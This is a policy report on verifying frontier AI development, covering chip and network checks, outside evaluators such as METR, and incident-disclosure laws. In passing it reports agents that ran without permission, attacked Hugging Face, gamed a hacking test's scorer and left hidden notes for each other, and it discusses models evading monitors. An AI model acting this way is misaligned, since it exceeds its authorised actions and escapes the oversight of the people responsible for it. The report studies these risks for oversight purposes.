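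**Network measurements** are harder to fake. Inspectors could divide a data centre into small groups of chips and put meters on the cables between them. To train one large model across several groups, the chips have to exchange updates to its weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, every exchange is two terabytes and takes almost four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Training normally needs an exchange every few seconds or minutes. Sending customers 100,000 tokens a second would use less than 1% of the same connection. Limiting the speed of these connections could therefore prevent ordinary large-scale training while still allowing chatbots.

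The meters are standard technology, but each side would have to trust equipment it might not have built and make sure there were no hidden cables. Newer training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the limit. The limit would also do little to stop automated research, because agents can share ideas and code as text.

**Re-running sampled computations** gives the strongest evidence. During a training run, the company saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a hash of each one, so that it can't change them unnoticed later. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next and check whether the results match. If the company has falsified 1% of the intervals, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

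This only tests work the company has declared. To find undeclared work, inspectors need to account for every chip's time. For example, 100,000 chips provide 10 million chip-days over 100 days. If verified runs used 8.5 million, the company has to explain the other 1.5 million.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, and large groups of chips may add them in a different order when a run is repeated, so the results may not match exactly even if the company reported the run honestly. Inspectors have to allow for small differences without letting a cheat hide something in them. They also need the weights and training data, which no company would hand to a rival state, so the repeat would have to take place on a sealed computer that both sides trusted. Hashing is routine, and so is repeating small computations, but doing this for a frontier model between two hostile governments would first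 take a good deal of engineering.

### What the US and China have agreed so far

None of these methods appears in what the US and China have announced. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In their texts, Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

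On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the US restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither country could confirm from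 satellite images that the other was keeping this promise.

The incident channel is more modest and may be more useful. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer system could be mistaken for a government attack, and a quick message might prevent retaliation. But a government can only report incidents it knows about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share with each other.

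## What do evaluators learn when companies let them in?

Counting a data centre's cooling fans doesn't show what its chips are doing, but evaluators inside the company can ask. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outside evaluators test unreleased models and study internal information. The evaluators' conclusions sometimes differed from those the companies had published. But the companies decided whom to admit and what to show them, and usually had some control over what the public could read.

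### Kinds of access

There is no standard scale of access. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one attempt, a framework of four "AI Assurance Levels" from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which launched in January 2026. The table below sorts access more simply, by what the evaluator can see.

| Access | Questions it can answer | What the evaluator still can't tell |
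|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can customers do with the released model? | Whether the company has a better one |
| Unreleased models | What could the company's own agents do? | How staff use and supervise them |
| Full reasoning text | Why did the model act as it did, and did it recognise the test? | What it worked out without writing |
| Internal documents and data | How did the company train the model, how well does it monitor its agents, and how fast is it progressing? | Anything that nobody recorded or the evaluator didn't think to request |
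| Staff interviews | How do the people closest to the work interpret the evidence? | Whether their impressions are right |
| Continuing presence on site | Does the company follow its own rules between reports? | Whatever is outside the agreed scope |

Evaluators also have secrets to keep, because a company that can read their test questions can train its next model on them. MINT Lab quotes Google DeepMind staff describing a privately run test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect such privacy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

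Testing has limits even when evaluators get more access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to use test results to conclude much about a model outside the settings in which it was tested.

### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on this access more broadly than any single-company review. It concerns "rogue deployments", which METR defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Between February 16 and March 16, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing.

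METR divided the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). Tests of a model are most useful for judging its means, and its written reasoning can help in judging its motive. Opportunity depends largely on the company's security and monitoring, so an evaluator with access only to the model can't judge it.

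METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. When METR published the report on May 19, OpenAI's agents had already been leaving each other notes on an internal server for a week. In July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started these agents, so this was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but it fits METR's assessment fairly well because the agents did a great deal without permission and people could still stop them once they noticed.

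METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft for their information a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

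Any company could also withdraw silently before approving any of its information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Suppose ten companies start, two have alarming results, and one of those two withdraws. The report will then show alarming results at one company in nine, or 11%, when the true share was 20%.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note in the text.

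METR is unusually frank about how its relationships with the companies affected the report. It needs their goodwill to get access, and it says this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. For example, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out indefensible claims is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons is probably a greater loss to readers, because a regulator or a customer would want to know which company supervised its agents worst.

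A METR staff member who ran the process described it on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to decide in advance what argument to make about risk, then write questions obviously connected to it. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. METR's contacts at each company passed the answers up to lawyers and communications staff, and METR then received an official response. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" without having the building's blueprints.

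Among other things, METR asked four companies whether their models had designs that let them think in something other than English. All four said they didn't use such designs. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose looped layers let it do more of its reasoning between written words. OpenAI's answer may well have been accurate in the spring, but METR could soon learn little from it about OpenAI's newest model.

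The redaction process also limited whom METR could consult. According to Planned Obsolescence, for months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had supplied. When the group could talk to more of its peers, the peers raised many new considerations.

### What private evidence changed in METR's reviews

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. These reviews give a clearer idea of what private evidence adds, because Anthropic had already stated its own conclusions.

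The first concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of this. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and interviews with key staff. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist to confirm assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. It then asked follow-up questions, including how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

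METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's report, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, and by then Anthropic had dealt with many of the original 23. The private evidence also let METR agree that the conclusion covered Opus 4.1, which it could not have established from the public report alone.

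This evidence didn't resolve METR's main disagreement. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, because a model may not need to write down simple thoughts. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered their scope, the reasons given for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of its disagreements. It found the redactions relatively small and, on balance, justified. Readers therefore knew roughly what kind of information was missing and that an outsider who had seen it considered the omissions reasonable.

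In March 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the second version generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places.

METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and six months later METR found such a speed-up at the company.

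METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion about risk in Anthropic's report if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR also noted that neither the report nor its May review applied to Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic's staff had been using since February.

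In the autumn, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, with very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

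METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of its 11-week study of acceleration at Anthropic, so it could compare the company's claims with extensive internal data. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the acceleration threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the wording that took effect in July, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

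METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also found that the public report had understated the acceleration. In the same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. So the private evidence changed METR's view of how fast Anthropic was moving, but not of how dangerous its models were in July. How fast Anthropic is moving still matters because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and its internal monitoring more thorough by the time it reaches the threshold. These measures may be late if Anthropic is slow to recognise that it has reached it.

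METR's published reports left out more when it had more access. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, for which reviewers saw one document, but it removed more than half of the most informative evidence from the acceleration study. For example, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but readers can't see most of the reasoning behind that number.

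### Evaluators who stay

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. They might notice problems that nobody would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire.

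The table shows the arrangements in place or agreed by the end of November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, is the source for the OpenAI agreements, which date from November 16. The number of METR staff at Anthropic comes from Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
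| Anthropic | Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture | Embedded evaluation | Anthropic pays, and had not settled access and reporting when it named Faculty |
| Anthropic | METR | Embedded evaluation | Six staff with "employee-like" access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
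| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Reading activations to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

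OpenAI's agreements are more limited than Altman's pledge. thezvi points out that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can talk only to certain people, and won't check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The company calls these assessments a first phase and says they fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement AI executives signed in September.

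Apollo's terms are more detailed. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know that something is missing, which the silent exit in METR's pilot did not guarantee. But interviews are most useful for learning what nobody has written down, and the restriction on publishing what employees say makes them less useful for that.

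McCandlish said METR's acceleration study was separate from the embedded evaluations, so its findings don't show what embedding adds. Apollo's four months will end around March 2027.

### Independence, funding and staff

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to it. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

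The companies understandably fear leaks, since an evaluator who has worked inside one company could carry its methods to another. Reuters reports that they discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But employees may say less with a colleague in the room, and evaluators who know only one company can't tell whether its practices are unusually bad.

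Staff may already be cautious about what they volunteer to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The firings may have that effect even if OpenAI's account is correct.

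Evaluators can also have personal reasons to be lenient. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of METR's acceleration study during the project. The co-author declined, and METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in this position to withdraw from the work. METR said none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, but it had acknowledged in May that some had strong social ties to people at AI companies. These ties don't show that METR softened its findings, and its May and November reviews contained conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed.

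Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide notes that evaluators had published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. Reuters reports that the letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, also asks for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

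The alternative is for someone else to pay. METR's donors committed around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Few evaluators can expect to raise as much, and donors can lose interest. Public funding or a levy on all frontier developers would avoid both problems, but nobody has set up either.

Even well-funded evaluators have few people. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with what they are allowed to read. Whether six is enough depends on the task. Four METR researchers produced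 a useful estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in at most 44 person-weeks, but a team of that size could not confirm that nothing had gone wrong anywhere in the company.

Reports can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR published its Frontier Risk Report two months after the assessment period ended. It published its review of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, when the company had already finished training at least two newer models. Embedded evaluators could warn the company's managers much sooner, but the public will still have to wait for negotiations over what the evaluators may publish.

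### Should outsiders see all the research?

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has proposed replacing these negotiations with "total research transparency". Under its Plan A, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, and everyone could see or do almost anything that an AI researcher could, including reading training code and model designs and running experiments. Model weights and customers' data would remain secret.

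The METR staff member writing on Planned Obsolescence supports the idea in principle. Outside scientists would not have to guess in advance which information mattered, and could discuss it with anyone from the start. Rules would also be easier to enforce. For example, many companies say they don't want to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, but several have reported doing so by accident. If their training code were public, researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and the motive, could spot such a mistake. It would also be much harder for a company to train a secret loyalty into a model that governments or armies rely on.

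The most obvious objection is that the companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets. The staff member concedes this and adds that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. Publishing everything could also spread dangerous methods. Someone who can run any training experiment on a frontier model might train away its refusal to help with cyberattacks, unless somebody checks the experiments first. If a company published its methods without an international agreement, competitors with enough chips could use them to go faster, the risk McCandlish gave as a reason for Anthropic's redactions.

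Plan A tries to answer the last objection by also regulating the competition for computing power. But it depends on a treaty that goes far beyond anything the United States and China have agreed to. The staff member expects the world will have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

Limited access carries some of the same risks on a smaller scale, because every evaluator who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators who work on the company's computers don't need to take much data away, so embedding them may be safer than sending them the data.

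Companies could also publish much more without revealing their methods. In November, OpenAI released research on how much AI was speeding up its own work, with richer data than METR's report on Anthropic, according to Mother Jones. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found that its models were improving only slightly faster than before. OpenAI chose the data itself, so an independent check would still be valuable. But its decision to publish makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that such figures must stay secret.

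## What must companies tell governments and the public?

The law requires frontier developers to disclose some information about catastrophic risks and serious incidents, but not about the pace of progress. OpenAI published its figures on acceleration without being legally required to, and no law stopped Anthropic from redacting METR's figures.

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. Meta has not signed, so it must show that it complies in another way.

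The table is based on California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, and METR's (2026) comparison of all four regimes, last updated in July. New York's fines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the EU's come from Article 101 of the AI Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
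|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties also require revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations for the EU market, with exceptions |
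| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | As in California | As in California | Part of the report due before a model's release |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
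| What the public gets | A safety framework and a report with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. California can fine a company for not following the framework it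 wrote.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. If Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July, as Reuters' source said, the company was taking in $1 million every eight minutes. A fine of 3% of that annual revenue would be almost $2 billion.

### An intrusion discovered on day 10

Suppose an unreleased model breaks into another organisation's computers on day 0 and its developer finds out on day 10. The table shows the latest day each report is due, assuming the EU's deadlines also run from discovery.

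| Report | Latest day | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency report in any of the three states | 11 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU, critical infrastructure | 12 | Serious disruption |
| New York and Illinois, ordinary report | 13 | A "critical safety incident" |
| EU, cybersecurity | 15 | A serious breach |
| California, ordinary report | 25 | A "critical safety incident" |
| EU, property | 25 | Serious harm |
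| California, summary on internal use | About 100 | The last summary went out on day 9, and the company has assessed the risk |

In the three states, the company may not have to file an incident report. Under California's definition, which Illinois copies and New York's resembles, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. If the model just copied files, the break-in would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack met this definition, because it began in a hacking test and the agents aimed many of their tricks at the test's scorer.

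It is also unclear whether the EU's rules would apply. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act also defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems rather than models. The European Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", but they aren't binding. That wording clearly covers the theft of model weights, but it's less clear that it covers a model's attack on someone else. However, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists cyberattacks among the incidents companies must report under the code.

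Small differences in wording can also move a deadline. Under the first signed version of New York's RAISE Act, the 72 hours ran from when the company determined that an incident had occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Under the Illinois text, they run from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that had evidence of an incident on day 10 but took two weeks to decide could report on day 27 under the New York version, but might have to report by day 13 under the Illinois text.

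None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers the model entered. California's officials may pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention victims or foreign governments. Any member of the public, including a victim who notices the intrusion, can report it to the state, but the state only has to review reports from developers.

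The code's follow-up rules are stricter than California's. A company that has signed the EU code must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident and then, within 60 days, a final report explaining the causes. In California, a company may amend its first report if it learns more.

### What the rules leave unseen

A company can comply with all four regimes, as METR describes them, without reporting how fast its models are improving or how much of its research is done by AI. If its California framework included an acceleration threshold like Anthropic's, the company would have to do what it had promised on reaching that threshold. But it could leave the threshold out, or change it and publish a justification within 30 days.

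A model that a company uses only internally doesn't trigger California's public report either, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Only the summaries on internal use cover such a model, and the law exempts them from public-records requests and restricts them to officials who need to know. From January 2027, California will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but with anonymised totals, so readers will learn very little about any one company.

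The revenue threshold creates a larger gap. Suppose a company with rich investors trains an enormous model, sells nothing and uses the model only for research. California would require it to report critical safety incidents, but not to publish a framework or send summaries on internal use. It wouldn't be fined for failing to report an incident, because the fines apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. The gap hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenues are far above the threshold, but this hypothetical case is close to the secret takeoff that Stix and colleagues worried about. A secret government project could also be exempt, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

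Better algorithms weaken the computing thresholds. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a company can match the performance of a 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, and with fewer than 10²⁵ soon after. At the ninefold rate that Stix and colleagues considered, the number of operations needed would fall below 10²⁵ in just over a year. From 2027, a California agency must review the definitions annually and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

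Finally, a company can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. If the developer in the example had taken 100 days to notice the intrusion, the deadlines would have moved back by 90 days. The laws may therefore do little about those long delays in the 2026 incidents that were caused by slow detection. Evidence may also disappear before a company detects an incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants companies to record early warning signs before anything goes wrong because it considers them easy to lose or overwrite. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* reports that the EU's code requires companies to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years. Such a requirement might have reduced the gaps METR found in OpenAI's transcripts.

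### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, auditors will get unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under the law, and any other material they reasonably need. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

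METR describes this as a check of procedure. The auditor checks whether the company wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports, but not whether its models are safe. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. Still, an auditor who can compare a public statement with the internal version would have a good chance of noticing a discrepancy like the one between Anthropic's two accounts of its speed-up, if the statement was part of the required reports.

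Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, but the company may pay for the audit if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, so whether it could audit Anthropic may depend on how broadly Illinois interprets "financial interest".

### What else should companies disclose?

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies should give assurances about how they use their models, including those they never release. It acknowledged that companies couldn't share everything, because openness sometimes conflicts with security. METR followed up that June with a post on the information that would make frontier AI risks visible.

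The most detailed list so far is in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* by Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026). It covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining training systems, even if customers can use the model too. They argue that most risks depend on how much freedom the model has inside the company.

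The table gives their main items and reasons. The last column compares them with what California already requires.

| What to disclose | Why | Required in California? |
|---|---|---|
| How internal models are related to released ones | Outsiders can infer what safety training they had and trace their influence on later models | No |
| How their abilities differ from those of public models, including scores on research benchmarks | Reveals jumps in dangerous or research-related skills | Only in so far as it appears in a risk summary |
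| Share of computing for running models that goes to internal ones | Models can do more with more computing, and a shift suggests automation | No |
| Tasks, and how long agents work without human direction | Shows how much damage an accident could do | No |
| Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Undetected errors or sabotage could spread to the next model | No |
| Safeguards, and how the company has tried to defeat them | Outside experts can find weaknesses | General approach only |
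| Scores on tests of misalignment and monitorability | Shows whether the safeguards suit the model | No |
| Who may use the models, and for what | Helps in judging the risk from insiders and from concentrated power | General governance only |
| Which worrying behaviours the company looks for, and how it would respond | Shows whether it has a plan | Only for critical safety incidents |

Charnock and colleagues would begin with four of these: how abilities differ from those of public models, what the safeguards are, how much of the training process people review, and which behaviours the company watches for. They chose these four partly because companies already collect much of this information for other reports.

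The difference in abilities would probably have been the most useful of the four in 2026, when the public had no scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. Disclosing the share of computing used internally, which isn't among the four, would give outsiders information that satellite images can't.

They propose a new report after every significant change and at least every 90 days. A company that improves by 28.5 points a year on Epoch's index, as in the earlier example, would gain about 7 points in 90 days, which is almost the difference between o1 and GPT-5. A quarterly report could therefore be well out of date by the time the next one appears.

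### Employees who speak up

Employees can report some of what their company leaves out. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that such a disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

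Other employees in California have the state's general protection for people who report illegal conduct, but rapid progress isn't illegal. A researcher without safety duties might have no protection for telling the state that AI had begun to do most of her company's research, unless she reasonably believed the company had broken a law, for example by misleading the public about it.

Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on SB 53's list of recipients, so an employee who gave METR confidential information without permission would probably have to look elsewhere for protection. This makes the reported fear among OpenAI's staff easier to understand. One of Illinois's new provisions protects good-faith disclosure of any violation of the Act without naming who may receive it, so METR thinks it could cover disclosures to the press. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects employees with contracts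 under EU law, and the European AI Office accepts reports online.

### What investors learn

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, which describes the main risks to its business. Investors can sue over important errors or omissions, so the company's lawyers have good reason to include bad news. Anthropic's 2026 filing went further than its August risk report in warning about the acceleration threshold. But the company had made three more months of progress by then, so the difference may not be due to liability.

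Securities law requires listed companies to disclose what matters to shareholders. If a model broke into a small charity's website, the intrusion might be alarming evidence about the model but have no effect on the share price. Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but this rule covers attacks on their own information systems. A private company with a few large investors doesn't have to file any of these disclosures.

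### Voluntary promises

Companies have also voluntarily promised openness. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies agreed to be open about how they manage risks. They can withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and they decide when this exception applies.

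The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 has a similar weakness. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI, for example, has decided for itself that its limited agreements with outside evaluators are enough to comply. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. These measures could be useful, and the companies can start on them more than a year before the Illinois audits begin.

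### Could Washington override the states?

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. CIO Dive reports that an executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court.

Congress could override the state laws directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the administration still wants one national law to replace the state ones. A bill that cancelled the state laws without replacing them would end the quarterly summaries, the incident reports to state agencies and the Illinois audits. Developers would still have to report to the European AI Office about models they sell in the EU, so European officials could know more about American companies than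 American officials do.

A federal law could also improve on the current rules, for example by setting a single deadline for the whole country. California can already let companies follow a federal standard for incident reports if that standard is at least as strict as its own, and Illinois' Senate added the condition that the federal standard must include independent audits. These clauses help companies avoid duplicate reports, but they wouldn't protect the state laws if Congress decided to override them.

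### Is disclosure worth the trouble?

Companies object to the cost of reporting. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a procedure. After that, it can reuse much of what it already writes for system cards and regulators. If reporting took 20 people at $1 million each per year, it would cost $20 million a year, or about 0.05% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter. The more serious problem is probably that reporting would take up the time of the few safety researchers who know the answers.

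The need for secrecy is a better objection to disclosure. Reporting a sudden shift of computing power to internal research could reveal a company's plans and push its rivals to make the same shift. A detailed account of its monitoring could help a hacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or evaluators under confidentiality agreements. They also say that the methods a company uses to make a model behave well are usually safe to describe, but the particular safeguards that catch violations often aren't. This would deal with most of the security problem. But regulators can leak information too, and the public would again have to trust someone else's reading of the evidence.

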